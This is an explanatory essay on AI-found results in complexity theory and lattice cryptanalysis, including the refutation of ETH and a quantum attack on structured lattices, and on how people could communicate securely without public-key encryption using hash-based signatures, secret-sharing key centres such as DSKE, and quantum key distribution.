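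On 26 October 2026 OpenAI announced a proof that the exponential time hypothesis is false. Its internal model had found the proof on 16 October, and the proof checker Lean had confirmed it the next day, according to Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial*. A few hours after the announcement, Anthropic published a separate proof, which its own model had also found on 16 October (Geekweek's *Sztuczna inteligencja obaliła słynną hipotezę. Matematycy łapią się za głowy*). Each proof gives an algorithm that counts the solutions of a puzzle in 2^O(n log log n/√log n) steps. The bound that Lean checked for OpenAI is slightly weaker than the one in the written paper but still refutes the hypothesis (Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času*). The algorithms also refute a stronger hypothesis about puzzles with longer conditions.

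OpenAI chose Impagliazzo, Paturi and Ryan Williams of MIT to lead a review of the proof. The three wrote that nobody should take their involvement as certification, and asked for all the raw data, which OpenAI agreed to publish. Impagliazzo said he was completely shocked that everything had happened on the same day. He would have preferred a human to find the proof and explain the thinking behind it, according to The News International's *AI models challenge one of Computer Science's biggest assumptions*. Williams had doubted the hypothesis for years and felt vindicated.

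The new method is still far from efficient. If the constant hidden in the O were 1, the method would save nothing at 65,536 switches, and the exponent would fall to half of n only at 2²⁵⁶ switches, close to the number of atoms in the observable universe. The true constants are much worse. In *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, Majdoddin (2026) calculated how large a puzzle must be before Anthropic's algorithm beats the best earlier ones. In the easiest case, with as many conditions as switches, the puzzle needs about 2⁴²⁰ conditions even after Majdoddin's improvements. For 3SAT in general, it needs about 2 to the power 8.6 billion switches, a number that would take a gigabyte to write in binary. OpenAI's algorithm needs even larger puzzles.

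Majdoddin proved that, under a simplified cost model, no algorithm built on the same plan as Anthropic's can gain an advantage on general 3SAT with fewer than about 2⁶⁰⁰⁰ switches. Better engineering won't close a gap that large. A usable method would need a different kind of construction, which nobody has found.

Codebreaking faces a further obstacle, because a 3SAT puzzle that describes the search for an AES key needs switches for all the cipher's intermediate bits as well as the 128 bits of the key. If the puzzle has 30,000 switches, even an algorithm that took only 2^√n steps for n switches, a far greater advance than the one in October, would need about 2¹⁷³ steps, more than the 2¹²⁸ needed to try every key.

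OpenAI's science lead reportedly said that the company had checked that the result doesn't break existing encryption. This comes from Twyman's blog post *Another AI Breakthrough*, which relays a chatbot's summary, so it is weak evidence of what OpenAI said, but the claim is consistent with the arithmetic. According to the same post, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, still thinks P probably does not equal NP, while Williams said computer scientists should now give more weight to the possibility that it does.

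The refutation also damages complexity theory less than the headlines suggested. Anthropic estimates that more than 800 papers relied on ETH. Brunner and colleagues show that many of their conclusions survive under an older and weaker assumption from 1990, the Satisfiability Hypothesis, which rules out algorithms that take 2^(n^c) steps for any fixed c below 1, such as 0.99. The new algorithms are not that fast. One example of a surviving result concerns the problem of finding a round trip through every point of a network with no crossing lines. ETH implied that nobody could solve it in substantially fewer than 2^√n steps, and the older hypothesis still rules out solving it in 2^(n^0.49). For a network of a million points, the exponent changes from 1,000 to 871.

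### 3SUM and all-pairs shortest paths

Three weeks before ETH was refuted, an internal Anthropic model refuted two hypotheses about much easier problems. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) simplified and strengthened the model's proof.

The 3SUM problem is to decide whether a list of n numbers contains three that add up to zero. A standard method takes about n² steps, and the hypothesis was that nobody could lower the exponent. The new algorithm takes n^1.9992 steps. On a list of a billion numbers, that saves less than 2% of the steps, ignoring overhead. The list would need about 2¹²⁵⁰ numbers before the algorithm halved the work. The all-pairs shortest paths problem is to find the quickest route between every two places on a map, and its exponent falls from 3 to 2.9995.

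Both problems already had efficient algorithms, so neither could protect a secret the way factoring does. No deployed scheme depends on either hypothesis. The problems could matter only in fine-grained cryptography, where the attacker's work is at most a fixed power of the honest users' work. *Hardness Self-Amplification in Linear Algebra and Fine-Grained Cryptography* (2026) gives Merkle's puzzles as the founding example, which rely on a hash function rather than on 3SUM.

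### A quantum attack on structured lattices

Anthropic's papers of 30 November are closer to Pimpale's subject, because many browsers and messaging apps already use ML-KEM. ML-KEM's security depends on a version of learning with errors (LWE), the problem of solving noisy equations used in Regev's scheme.

In plain LWE, the public numbers in the equations form a large random grid. The structured versions generate most of the grid from a small part of it (*Beyond LWE*, 2026). For example, if the first row is (3, 1, 4, 2), each later row is the row above with its last number moved to the front and its sign changed. The next three rows are (−2, 3, 1, 4), (−4, −2, 3, 1) and (−1, −4, −2, 3), so four numbers determine all sixteen. Schemes that use one such block rely on Ring-LWE, and schemes that arrange several blocks in a square rely on Module-LWE. The smallest version of ML-KEM has a 512 by 512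 grid of 262,144 numbers, built from four blocks that take only 1,024 numbers to describe.

Cryptographers knew that this regularity might help an attacker, but nobody had found a way to use it against ML-KEM. According to the official security analysis of Kyber, as ML-KEM was called during the contest, the best known attacks "do not make use of the structure in the lattice" (quoted in the cr.yp.to blog, 2026). In March 2026, PQShield (2026) similarly concluded that attacks on the algebraic structure did no better than general ones for the three sizes of ML-KEM.

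Anthropic's main paper contains a quantum algorithm that does use the structure to solve certain problems on structured lattices, including some variants of Ring-LWE and Module-LWE, in quasipolynomial time. Anthropic also published a Lean version of the main claims (Root.cz's *Claude objavil teoretický kvantový útok na mriežkové problémy*). One reviewer told NPR anonymously that "as a theoretical matter this does come as a surprise". The algorithm does not work on plain LWE and does not affect RSA, elliptic curves or AES.

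The fullest technical assessment comes from the Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of 21 independent cryptographers, several of whom had received the results from Anthropic two weeks earlier. IT-Administrator's *Anthropic rüttelt an Post-Quanten-Kryptografie* summarises it. Even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations would be far too few for the new attack to break ML-KEM-512 or ML-DSA-44, the smallest versions of the two standards. A machine that had performed a billion billion operations a second since the Big Bang would have completed about 2¹¹⁸. The new attack also needs far more computation than previously known attacks, which were already impractical.

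The group is concerned that if designers made keys larger by lengthening the blocks, security against quantum computers would increase much more slowly than anyone had thought. This doesn't apply to ML-KEM and ML-DSA, which keep every block at 256 numbers and add more blocks instead.

Some less common schemes use much longer blocks than ML-KEM does. They include the efficient versions of fully homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer work on data without decrypting it. CryptoPotato's *Vitalik Buterin Wants New Cryptography After Anthropic's Lattice Papers* reports that Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, listed two of these, BFV and CKKS, among the schemes affected and called the findings "for now galactic, but nevertheless serious". Others in the cryptocurrency business were less impressed, including Mert Mumtaz, who runs the infrastructure company Helius. Once the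 papers were out, he wrote that it was "incredible how much of a nothingburger this was" (The Block's *A complete nothingburger* (2026)). His judgment is about right for the keys that protect people's data today, but it overlooks that other algorithms usually follow the first of this kind.

### Why a better growth rate may not help an attacker

A quasipolynomial attack can take more computation than an exponential one at a given key length, because a growth rate only describes how the computation increases as keys get longer.

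Two invented formulas illustrate this. Suppose an old attack on a scheme of size n takes 2^(0.3n) steps, and somebody discovers a quasipolynomial one that takes 2^((log₂ n)³). These are not the real step counts for attacking ML-KEM or any other scheme, and a single number n can't distinguish longer blocks from more blocks. The last column gives the step count if a later improvement replaces the cube with a square.

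| Size n | Old attack, 2^(0.3n) | New attack, 2^((log₂ n)³) | Improved attack, 2^((log₂ n)²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 2¹⁵⁴ | 2⁷²⁹ | 2⁸¹ |
| 2,048 | 2⁶¹⁴ | 2¹³³¹ | 2¹²¹ |
| 4,096 | 2¹²²⁹ | 2¹⁷²⁸ | 2¹⁴⁴ |
| 8,192 | 2²⁴⁵⁸ | 2²¹⁹⁷ | 2¹⁶⁹ |

At n = 512, the new attack is worse than the old one by a factor of 2⁵⁷⁵. It becomes better than the old one between n = 4,096 and n = 8,192, but both would then take more than 2¹⁷⁰⁰ steps, so an attacker gains nothing.

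The improved attack would end the scheme. At n = 512 it takes 2⁸¹ steps, which a machine doing a billion billion a second would finish in four weeks. Longer keys would not help much. Multiplying n by 16 raises the number of steps in the old attack from 2¹⁵⁴ to 2²⁴⁵⁸, but in the improved one only from 2⁸¹ to 2¹⁶⁹. A theorist would call both of the newer attacks quasipolynomial, even though only the improved one is of any use.

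The review group's forecast therefore matters as much as its verdict. The group expects the algorithm to improve soon, and says the key question is whether improvements could ever make the actual standards easier to break, according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Found A Theoretical Weakness In Quantum-Resistant Encryption*. The growth rate doesn't answer that question. Anthropic looked for a way to turn the algorithm into a practical threat and didn't find one, which is mildly reassuring, but the company has good reason to keep trying with stronger models.

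Such claims are also harder to check than the attack on HAWK-256. Keegan Ryan, an engineer at the security firm Trail of Bits, said such findings are hard to verify because the machines they target don't exist. Even a machine-checked proof "does not necessarily establish the security implications attributed to it", as Knodel writes, because somebody still has to estimate the resources the algorithm would need on a real key.

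### Small gains on ordinary computers

An attack that runs on ordinary computers would be more alarming, because nobody would have to build a new machine first. Anthropic reported no better attack of that kind. However, the review group mentions recent classical attacks on structured lattices that are slightly subexponential: the exponent in their running time grows a little more slowly than the problem size. These attacks build on OpenAI's refutation of ETH, so that result has some bearing on cryptography after all.

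*Provable Subexponential Algorithms for NIST Third-Round Lattice Families* (October 2026) contains a similar result. It presents attacks on the lattice schemes in NIST's third round that, under certain conditions, run on ordinary computers in 2^O(n/ln ln n) steps and need as much memory. The attacks exploit the small secrets and errors that make lattice schemes fast, which is roughly where Barak suspected any weakness would lie. Researchers have long known that sufficiently small errors permit subexponential attacks.

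But ln ln n grows very slowly. It is about 1.9 when n is 1,024 and 5.4 when n is 10¹⁰⁰. At any practical size, the constant hidden in the O therefore matters far more than the division by ln ln n. These attacks show that the security of some lattice schemes grows a little more slowly than n, but they give no reason to think that an attacker can read anything today.

### Results that point the other way

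Anthropic's three other papers of 30 November support the security of unstructured lattices, which schemes such as FrodoKEM rely on. According to MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration*, the four papers show how solving one lattice problem can help solve another, and refine estimates of how well existing techniques work.

Links of this kind are the main way mathematicians strengthen an assumption they can't prove. If any method for solving problem B can also solve problem A, then B is at least as hard as A, and the years of failed attempts to solve A are evidence that B is hard too. The evidence is still conditional, because a fast method for B would also solve A.

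The review group thinks the results support the theory behind unstructured lattices, and Anthropic found no better quantum attack on them. The strength of that evidence depends on how hard the company tried. The group has asked AI labs to disclose which systems their models failed to break and how much effort they put into each attempt. With that information, a failed attack by a very capable model could be better evidence of security than another year without published attacks. Vinod Vaikuntanathan, an MIT cryptographer, told NPR that attempts by the best AI models to break cryptography are the only thing that would make people trust it more.

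AI models have also proved that some problems are hard, either unconditionally or unless P equals NP. One of the ten results that OpenAI announced in August concerns the closest vector problem, the task of finding the lattice point nearest to a given point. According to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*, solving this problem even approximately, to within a factor of n^(1/400), is as hard as 3SAT. For n = 1,000 that factor is about 1.017, so even finding a point at most 1.7% farther away than the nearest one is hard in the worst case. But lattice encryption relies on the hardness of much cruder approximations, with factors of about n or larger. Those problems belong to the class NP ∩ coNP, where few theorists expect a proof of this type to work.

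The most celebrated hardness proof of the year is even less directly connected to any cipher. On 23 November, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP that had been open since the late 1970s, as Scott Aaronson recounts in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026). The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow, in *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), called the result "for now, the most important computational complexity result of the year".

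The theorem compares two quantities computed from a square grid of numbers. For a grid with a and b in the top row and c and d below them, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. The definitions for larger grids also differ only in their signs. A computer can find the determinant of a 30 by 30 grid in about 27,000 steps, while the standard method for the permanent takes about 32 billion. VP ≠ VNP means that, over ordinary numbers, no formula-like procedure made of additions and multiplications can compute the permanent in a number of steps that grows only as a fixed power of the grid's size. As recently as August, OpenAI's model could prove only that such procedures need slightly more than n² steps.

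This is a proof of hardness, which cryptography lacks, but no deployed scheme relies on the permanent. The theorem concerns the hardest grids rather than the typical ones a key generator would produce, and the permanent has no trapdoor. The theorem also does not cover every method open to an attacker, who can compare numbers, round them and inspect their digits as well as add and multiply. Even a change of arithmetic can remove the difficulty. If only odd and even matter, adding bc gives the same result as subtracting it, so the permanent equals the determinant and is easy to compute.

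Mathematicians have proved very little about how hard problems are for computers as capable as an attacker's. *Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth* (2026) notes that nobody has shown that any problem in NP needs circuits that grow faster than linearly with the size of the input. Known lower bounds are only a few logic gates per bit of input. For a thousand-bit key, a bound of that size would prove that an attacker needs several thousand gates, while users want something like 2¹²⁸.

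### How far is this from a general break?

The published theorems give little direct support to Pimpale's claim that AI has "a real shot" at showing that every relevant scheme is breakable. None of them applies to key agreement in general. They don't change the known difficulty of factoring or discrete logarithms on ordinary computers, and the recent RSA work concerned short keys, unpadded RSA or better-tuned versions of Shor's quantum attack. They weaken the assumptions about structured lattices in the long run and somewhat strengthen those about unstructured lattices. By Pimpale's own test, AI has not yet found an efficient algorithm for any problem used to protect traffic.

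A better argument for his side is that ETH, 3SUM and all-pairs shortest paths had the same kind of support as the assumptions behind encryption, because capable people had tried for decades to find faster algorithms and failed. Three such beliefs collapsed within a month once AI models started work on them. Anyone whose confidence in ML-KEM comes mainly from the lack of a published attack ought to be less confident now than in September.

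The comparison is limited, though, because the failed hypotheses claimed an exact threshold, so even the smallest improvement could refute them, and an algorithm that saves 2% on a billion numbers did. Encryption has a wide safety margin. An attacker who improves the best method for breaking a 128-bit scheme by 2%, or even by a factor of a thousand, still can't read a message. A better parallel would be a hypothesis that left a wide margin and still proved false. The lattice algorithm comes closest, because it replaced exponential growth with far slower growth on a problem that experts had considered safe.

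Much also depends on what "relevant" means. If it covers every scheme that anyone could devise, a proof would have to account for proposals that are still appearing. *Using the Planted Clique Conjecture for Cryptography* (November 2026) bases public-key encryption partly on the problem of finding a hidden group in a random network, which Barak had listed among the candidates for one-way functions. If that construction holds up, the list of suitable problems is a little longer than Pimpale assumes. The scheme might provide little security in practice, because a known attack finds hidden groups in quasipolynomial time, but a general break would still have to cover it.

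If "relevant" means only the schemes that protect most traffic, an attacker would need much less: a fast method for discrete logarithms on elliptic curves and another for the structured lattices in ML-KEM, both working at the sizes in use. That would take two major discoveries and would not require a theory of key agreement. Nobody has published either method for ordinary computers, but AI models have started to solve problems of this kind.

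## How could people communicate securely without public-key encryption?

People would have to share a secret in advance, either with each other or with somebody they both trust. If public-key encryption were broken in general but one-way functions survived, the world would look like Minicrypt. Pimpale's description of everyday life in that world, published in AI Frontiers, mostly holds up. But engineers would have to replace some of the tools he expects to survive, and a careful design could give intermediaries less power than he expects.

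AES and hash functions would still work. People would have to replace most of today's digital signatures with ones built from one-way functions, which cryptographers have known how to make for fifty years.

### A signature on one bit

In a note on *Constructing Digital Signatures from a One Way Function* (2010), the computer scientist Leslie Lamport recalls proposing a solution as soon as Whitfield Diffie described the problem to him in a Berkeley coffee house around 1975. Reyzin's *Digital Signatures*, a set of lecture notes from Boston University, presents the solution for a one-bit message. Here f is any one-way function.

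1. Alice picks two long random numbers, x₀ and x₁, and keeps them secret.
2. She publishes f(x₀) and f(x₁), which together are her public key.
3. To sign the message 0 she reveals x₀. To sign the message 1 she reveals x₁.
4. Anyone can apply f to the number she revealed and compare the result with her public key.

If Alice has signed 0, a forger who wants to make it look as if she signed 1 must reverse f to find a number that f turns into f(x₁). But Alice can use the key only once, because signing both a 0 and a 1 would reveal both of her secrets.

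Reyzin proves that forging is about as hard as reversing f. Suppose somebody has a forging program that works 10% of the time, and wants to find a number that f turns into some output y. They make a public key with y in one of the two places, chosen at random, and fill the other place by applying f to a secret number they picked. The program may request one genuine signature before it forges the other. Half the time it requests the one they can produce, and then a successful forgery contains a number that f turns into y. They can therefore reverse f 5% of the time, which should be impossible for a one-way function.

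To sign a longer document, Alice hashes it to 256 bits and signs each bit separately. She needs 512 secret numbers, two for each bit. With 32-byte values, her public key is 16 kilobytes and her signature is 8 kilobytes. By the same proof, a forger's chance of success is at most 512 times the chance of reversing f, a loss of at most 9 bits of security.

Ralph Merkle found a way to sign many documents with one short public key. Alice makes many one-time keys, hashes them in pairs, and keeps hashing the results in pairs until a single hash remains, which she publishes as her public key. With four one-time keys, she can prove that the third belongs to the set by revealing the fourth and the hash of the first two, because anyone can then recompute the final hash. With a million keys, the proof takes 20 hashes.

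The modern descendant is SLH-DSA, which the US government adopted in NIST's *Stateless Hash-Based Digital Signature Standard* (2024). Its security depends only on properties of hash functions. Public keys take 32 to 64 bytes, and each key can sign 2⁶⁴ messages without the signer having to remember which one-time keys have been used. However, the signatures take 7,856 to 49,856 bytes, compared with 64 for a common elliptic-curve signature. According to NIST, the version with the smallest signatures needs 2.2 million hash calculations to sign once, or about a fifth of a second on an older server processor, and its signatures are still "too large for many applications".

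### Updates and cryptocurrencies

Pimpale is therefore right that digital signatures can survive, but wrong to imply that software updates and cryptocurrencies would carry on unchanged. A phone checks each update against a public key that the manufacturer built into the phone. If that key is for RSA or elliptic-curve signatures, the manufacturer has to send out a replacement key for hash-based signatures before anyone can forge the old ones. Once attackers can forge them, the phone can't tell the manufacturer's replacement key from an attacker's.

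Signature size matters less for updates than for most other uses. *Additional SLH-DSA Parameter Sets for Limited Signature Use Cases* (Moody and Dang, 2026) proposes smaller signatures for software, firmware and certificates, provided that each key is used to sign at most 2²⁴ times. A company that signed once an hour with the same key would take about 1,900 years to reach that limit.

Cryptocurrencies could survive in Minicrypt, but they would be harder to upgrade. Bitcoin and Ethereum use elliptic-curve signatures to authorise payments, so anyone who could compute discrete logarithms efficiently could find an owner's private key from the public one and spend the coins. The developers would have to agree on a new type of signature, and owners would then have to move their coins to new keys. Owners who have lost their old keys could not do this. Size is another obstacle, because even a block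 of four million bytes, roughly Bitcoin's maximum, has room for only about 500 of the smallest SLH-DSA signatures. *SLH-DSA / SPHINCS+ (FIPS 205)*, a page on a Bitcoin education site, reports that most of Bitcoin's post-quantum work has gone into hash-based signatures, and that developers posted a draft proposal for one in August 2026.

### Messages between people who have met

When Alice writes to Bob on Signal for the first time, her phone fetches Bob's public keys from Signal's server and combines them with her own private values to compute a shared secret. Bob's phone computes the same secret later from Alice's public values, so he can be offline when she writes. Signal's server handles only public values and encrypted text, so Alice and Bob don't have to trust the company with their messages. The calculation already combines an elliptic-curve method with a lattice method, in case one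 fails. A general break of public-key encryption would defeat both, and anyone who had recorded the public values, including Signal, could read the conversation.

Merkle's puzzles would give strangers only a modest advantage over an eavesdropper, so Pimpale suggests that people set up their keys in person, perhaps by scanning a QR code. This is technically easy. Bob's phone displays a random 32-byte key, Alice's phone scans it, and the two phones then use symmetric encryption. Signal users can already scan each other's codes to check that nobody has tampered with their keys. Those codes contain no secrets, but in Minicrypt the code would contain the secret key itself, so security camera footage of Bob's screen could let someone read every later message.

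Losing a phone would also be more serious, since Alice would have to meet all her contacts again. A friend who had met both Alice and Bob could pass a key between them, but the friend could then read their messages.

They would also lose a way to recover when someone steals their keys. Signal adds a fresh key agreement as a conversation goes back and forth, so a thief who secretly copies the keys from Alice's phone, and afterwards only listens, soon can't read new messages. Without key agreement, the phones could still replace their shared key with its own hash after each message and delete the old one. Because hashes are hard to reverse, a thief who copied the current key couldn't use it to read earlier messages, but could compute each new key and read every later message until Alice and Bob met again.

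### One trusted intermediary

Friends can meet in person to exchange a secret key, but a shopper can't visit every online shop before buying from it. A website could sign its pages to prove nobody had altered them, but readers could not privately send back a password or a card number. Pimpale's solution is an intermediary that shares a different long-term key with each user and each website. A million participants would then need a million keys, rather than one for every pair.

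Naor, Pinkas and Reingold (1999), in *Distributed Pseudo-random Functions and KDCs*, trace the idea to a 1978 protocol by Roger Needham and Michael Schroeder. Applied to a bookshop's website, a simplified version works like this:

1. Alice's browser tells the intermediary that she wants to reach the bookshop.
2. The intermediary generates a random session key.
3. It encrypts one copy of the session key with Alice's long-term key and another with the bookshop's. Each copy also names the other party, so an attacker can't substitute a copy from a different conversation.
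4. It sends both copies to Alice, who decrypts hers and forwards the other to the bookshop.
5. The bookshop decrypts its copy, and the two encrypt everything else with AES under the session key.

The 1978 protocol had a flaw: a thief who got hold of an old session key could resend the matching copy to the bookshop, which could not tell that it was out of date. Kerberos, a system that many companies use to log employees in to internal services, solves this by putting an expiry time on each copy. Large organisations have relied on Kerberos for decades, so the basic mechanism works. But an employer controls its own network and gives accounts to its own staff, and no organisation has that relationship with everyone who uses the web.

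Alice still needs a safe way to get her long-term key. Pimpale compares the intermediary to a mobile carrier, which shares a secret with each of its SIM cards. The phone and the network use this secret to prove their identities and to derive keys for the radio link. SIM cards show that companies can hand out secret keys to billions of people in physical form. But they protect much less than a web connection does, because the encryption ends at the carrier, which can listen to ordinary calls. Websites would also need keys, not just their visitors.

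### What the intermediary could do

The intermediary generates every session key, so it could read everything that Alice and the bookshop sent each other. It would also know whom she contacted and when. A dishonest certificate authority today has to intercept the connection and present a false key, which leaves evidence that someone may notice. An intermediary could instead decrypt a recording of the traffic without either party finding out.

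Pimpale adds that the intermediary could forge messages. This is true if Alice and the bookshop use only symmetric encryption, because anyone who holds the session key can write messages as well as read them. But hash-based signatures would still work, and Alice could sign her messages with a private key that the intermediary had never seen. The bookshop would need her genuine public key, which an independent certificate authority could vouch for. Alice would have to sign every message that mattered, and each signature would take nearly 8 kilobytes. That is too much for every click on a web page, but acceptable for a contract or a bank transfer.

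Recordings of old traffic would also lose the protection they get today from the fresh values generated for each connection. In the five steps above, the session key travels across the network, encrypted with a long-term key. An agency that had recorded Alice's traffic for ten years and then stole her long-term key could decrypt every session key in the recordings, and with those keys every session. If it copied the intermediary's database instead, it could do the same to every user whose traffic it had recorded.

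Replacing the long-term key with its hash after each session, and deleting the old one, would protect the earlier sessions. But Alice can't check whether the intermediary deletes old keys or saves session keys. She can limit the damage by using the intermediary only once for each website. During the first session, she and the bookshop could agree on a long-term key of their own and use it from then on. The intermediary could then read later sessions only if it had recorded the first one.

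If a single intermediary served everyone and went offline, nobody could start a conversation with a new contact. Naor and colleagues find problems with two common remedies. Copying the server to several places keeps the service running, but gives thieves more places to steal all the keys. Dividing users among separate intermediaries limits each theft, but it complicates connections between the groups, and each intermediary still knows all its users' secrets.

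### Three out of five

Pimpale proposes splitting the role among several providers so that, say, three out of five must cooperate to construct a session key. He mentions "secret-sharing techniques" without explaining them. The standard one, which Adi Shamir published in 1979, uses the fact that two points determine a straight line and three points determine a curve of the form a + bx + cx².

Suppose the session key is 7 and all arithmetic is modulo 17. Somebody picks two random numbers, here 3 and 2, to make the curve f(x) = 7 + 3x + 2x². The key is the value at x = 0, and each of the five providers gets one of the values at x = 1 to 5.

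| Provider | Calculation | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 + 3 + 2 = 12 | 12 |
| 2 | 7 + 6 + 8 = 21 | 4 |
| 3 | 7 + 9 + 18 = 34 | 0 |
| 4 | 7 + 12 + 32 = 51 | 0 |
| 5 | 7 + 15 + 50 = 72 | 4 |

Any three shares are enough to recover the key. For the first three providers, the value at zero is 3 times the first share, minus 3 times the second, plus the third. That gives 36 − 12 + 0 = 24, which leaves a remainder of 7. Other groups use different multipliers. For providers 3, 4 and 5, they are 10, −15 and 6, which again give 24 and so 7.

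Two providers who combine their shares learn nothing about the key. Providers 1 and 2 know that the key is 24 plus the third share, modulo 17, but they don't know the third share. If it is 0, the key is 7; if it is 1, the key is 8; and if it is 10, the key is 0. Each of the 17 possible keys matches exactly one value of the missing share. Because the numbers 3 and 2 were random, all 17 keys are equally likely, so this part of the design would be safe even against an AI with unlimited computing power and mathematical insight.

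A provider that created the shares would know the key, so *Distributed Symmetric Key Establishment* (Lin, Lo and colleagues, 2024) has the user's own device create them. The paper's system, DSKE, is close to what Pimpale proposes. Each provider first gives each user a private table of random numbers and keeps a copy. Alice's device later makes the shares and hides each one by adding a number from the matching table. If her share for provider 1 is 12 and her next number is 9, she adds them to get 21 and sends 4, the remainder modulo 17. Using the same arithmetic, the provider subtracts 9 to recover 12, adds 15, the next number in its table with Bob, and sends him 10. Bob subtracts 15 and gets 12. Once he has three shares, he can compute the key. Everyone erases each number after using it, so a thief who steals the tables later can't decrypt old recordings.

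### Altered shares and outages

A dishonest provider could pass on a false share. If provider 2 sends 5 instead of 4, the first three shares give 36 − 15 + 0 = 21, and Bob gets the key 4 instead of 7. With all five shares, he could try all ten groups of three. The four groups without provider 2's share all give 7, while the six with it give 4, 5, 11, 13, 12 and 16, so he can tell that provider 2's share is wrong.

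If two providers cheat, only one group of three is entirely honest, and Bob can't identify it by counting. So in DSKE, Alice computes a short tag from the key and sends it through every provider. Bob accepts a key only if it matches a tag delivered by at least three providers. Alice and Bob don't need to share a secret beforehand to do this, because the random value used to compute the tag travels inside the same shares.

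Lin and colleagues prove that with n providers and a threshold of k, users still get a correct and secret key if the number of dishonest providers is at most n − k or k − 1, whichever is smaller. The table applies this to five providers.

| Threshold | Providers that can read traffic together | Providers that can be offline | Dishonest providers the system tolerates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Any one | 4 | 0 |
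| 2 | Any two | 3 | 1 |
| 3 | Any three | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | Any four | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | All five | 0 | 0 |

Pimpale doesn't say why he chose three out of five, but of these thresholds it tolerates the largest number of dishonest providers. It also handles ordinary outages well. If each provider were offline 1% of the time, independently of the others, three or more would be down together for about five minutes a year, compared with 88 hours for a single provider.

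The system is secure only if the providers are independent. Pimpale writes that if they are in different jurisdictions, no single government's court order can force all of them to comply. But three of the five are enough to read everything, so if three were in the United States, Britain and Canada, which already share intelligence closely, those governments could do so together. To prevent this, the providers should be spread over at least three groups of allied countries, with no more than two in each group. Providers can also be too closely connected in other ways, for example if three of them run the same faulty software or rent servers from the same company.

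A provider that secretly kept its random numbers instead of erasing them could also hand them over years later. Three such providers could decrypt old recorded messages, so the providers have to remain trustworthy for as long as users need their messages to stay private.

Splitting the key doesn't hide who is talking to whom, either. In DSKE, the message to every provider names both parties, so a subpoena to one provider could reveal everyone Alice used that provider to talk to. Pimpale correctly writes that one corrupt provider couldn't decrypt anything, but he doesn't mention this leak. Signal's server already handles similar information today, but with DSKE five organisations would have it instead of one.

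### Earlier designs and trials

People could build on research into distributed key centres that goes back to the 1990s. Naor and colleagues cite earlier work by Li Gong on sending a key through several servers, some of which may alter it. In *A Simple Method for Generating and Sharing Pseudo-Random Functions*, Micali and Sidney designed a way for several parties to share control of a secret function, and applied it to systems like the Clipper chip, the US government's scheme for holding copies of telephone encryption keys.

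Naor and colleagues wanted the servers to compute keys on demand, without storing one for every pair of users or talking to each other. One of their three methods relies on a version of the Diffie–Hellman assumption, so it would fail in Minicrypt, but another needs only symmetric tools. If three of five servers were required, this method would use ten secret keys, one for each pair of servers, and give each key to the three servers outside that pair. Any three servers together hold all ten keys, but any two lack exactly one. Each server uses its keys to scramble the names of the two users, and the users combine the results into a session key. With 20 servers, the method needs 190 keys for a threshold of three and 167,960 for a threshold of ten, so it suits only small groups or low thresholds.

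The remaining method is fast and doesn't depend on any hardness assumption, as long as an attacker learns no more than a fixed number of session keys, which could be several million. It also lets the servers refresh their secrets, perhaps once a day, without changing the function they compute. A thief would then have to break into three servers on the same day.

DSKE has been tested in several small trials. Lo, Montagna and von Willich (2022), in *Distributed Symmetric Key Exchange*, ran a private network between two distant users through providers on Amazon servers thousands of kilometres away. The network carried more than 50 megabits a second, with delays below 70 milliseconds. The 2024 trial had three providers and nine clients, including five iPhones with a messaging app. In a separate test, adding DSKE keys to an existing private network left its speed almost unchanged.

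These results show that the system is fast enough, but they are weaker evidence that it can be trusted. Most of the researchers, including everyone who wrote the 2022 paper, worked for Quantum Bridge Technologies, the company developing the system. Two of the three providers in the 2024 trial ran on Amazon's servers, and two were enough to set up a key, so Amazon hosted enough providers to reconstruct every key. The iPhones received their first random numbers in QR codes that the providers sent online. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that the app only shows how the system could work if that delivery were secure. The phone trial therefore did not test the hardest part of Pimpale's plan, which is delivering the first secret safely.

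Individuals could manage the amount of random data needed. Judging by figures from one of the tests, each new key uses about 560 bits of a user's table with each provider. One gigabyte per provider would last 39 years at a thousand connections a day. A website with a billion connections a day would use 70 gigabytes a day per provider and need constant deliveries. It could instead stretch a short secret with AES, which gives up the protection against unlimited computing power but is reasonable in Minicrypt.

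### Quantum key distribution

Quantum key distribution (QKD), which Pimpale doesn't mention, protects a key with physics instead of mathematics. In the best-known version, Alice sends Bob single particles of light, each carrying a random bit in one of two incompatible forms. Bob guesses which form to measure for each particle. Afterwards they tell each other which forms they used and keep only the bits where their forms matched. An eavesdropper who measures the particles on the way also has to guess, and her wrong guesses cause errors in about a quarter of the bits Alice and Bob keep. They compare a sample of these bits and discard the key if they find too many errors.

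Quantum key distribution (QKD) would still work in Minicrypt. Impagliazzo and Rudich's attack requires Eve to have a perfect copy of everything Alice and Bob send, and she can't copy the single particles of light used in QKD without disturbing them. QKD lets strangers agree on a key, as long as they can prove who they are. NSA's *Post-Quantum Cybersecurity Resources* says QKD can't provide that proof by itself and needs either keys delivered beforehand or asymmetric cryptography. Hash-based signatures are a form of asymmetric cryptography that would still work.

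The NSA notes that quantum key distribution (QKD) requires special equipment and either a dedicated optical fibre or a direct line of sight, so users can't install it as software on a phone. An attacker can stop the exchange just by disturbing the line. Real devices also fall short of the ideal physics, and researchers have demonstrated several attacks on commercial systems.

Distance also limits QKD. Lin and colleagues put the theoretical limit at about 400 kilometres for a rate of around 100 bits a second, so a link from London to New York, nearly 5,600 kilometres, would need at least 13 relays. In ordinary relay networks, each relay handles the key in readable form, so any one of them could leak it. Pimpale's three-of-five design is safer, and after the first delivery it needs only an internet connection. Lin and colleagues found a more modest use for QKD in refilling the random tables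 of customers near a provider. Their test produced 2,800 bits a second over 200 metres of fibre.

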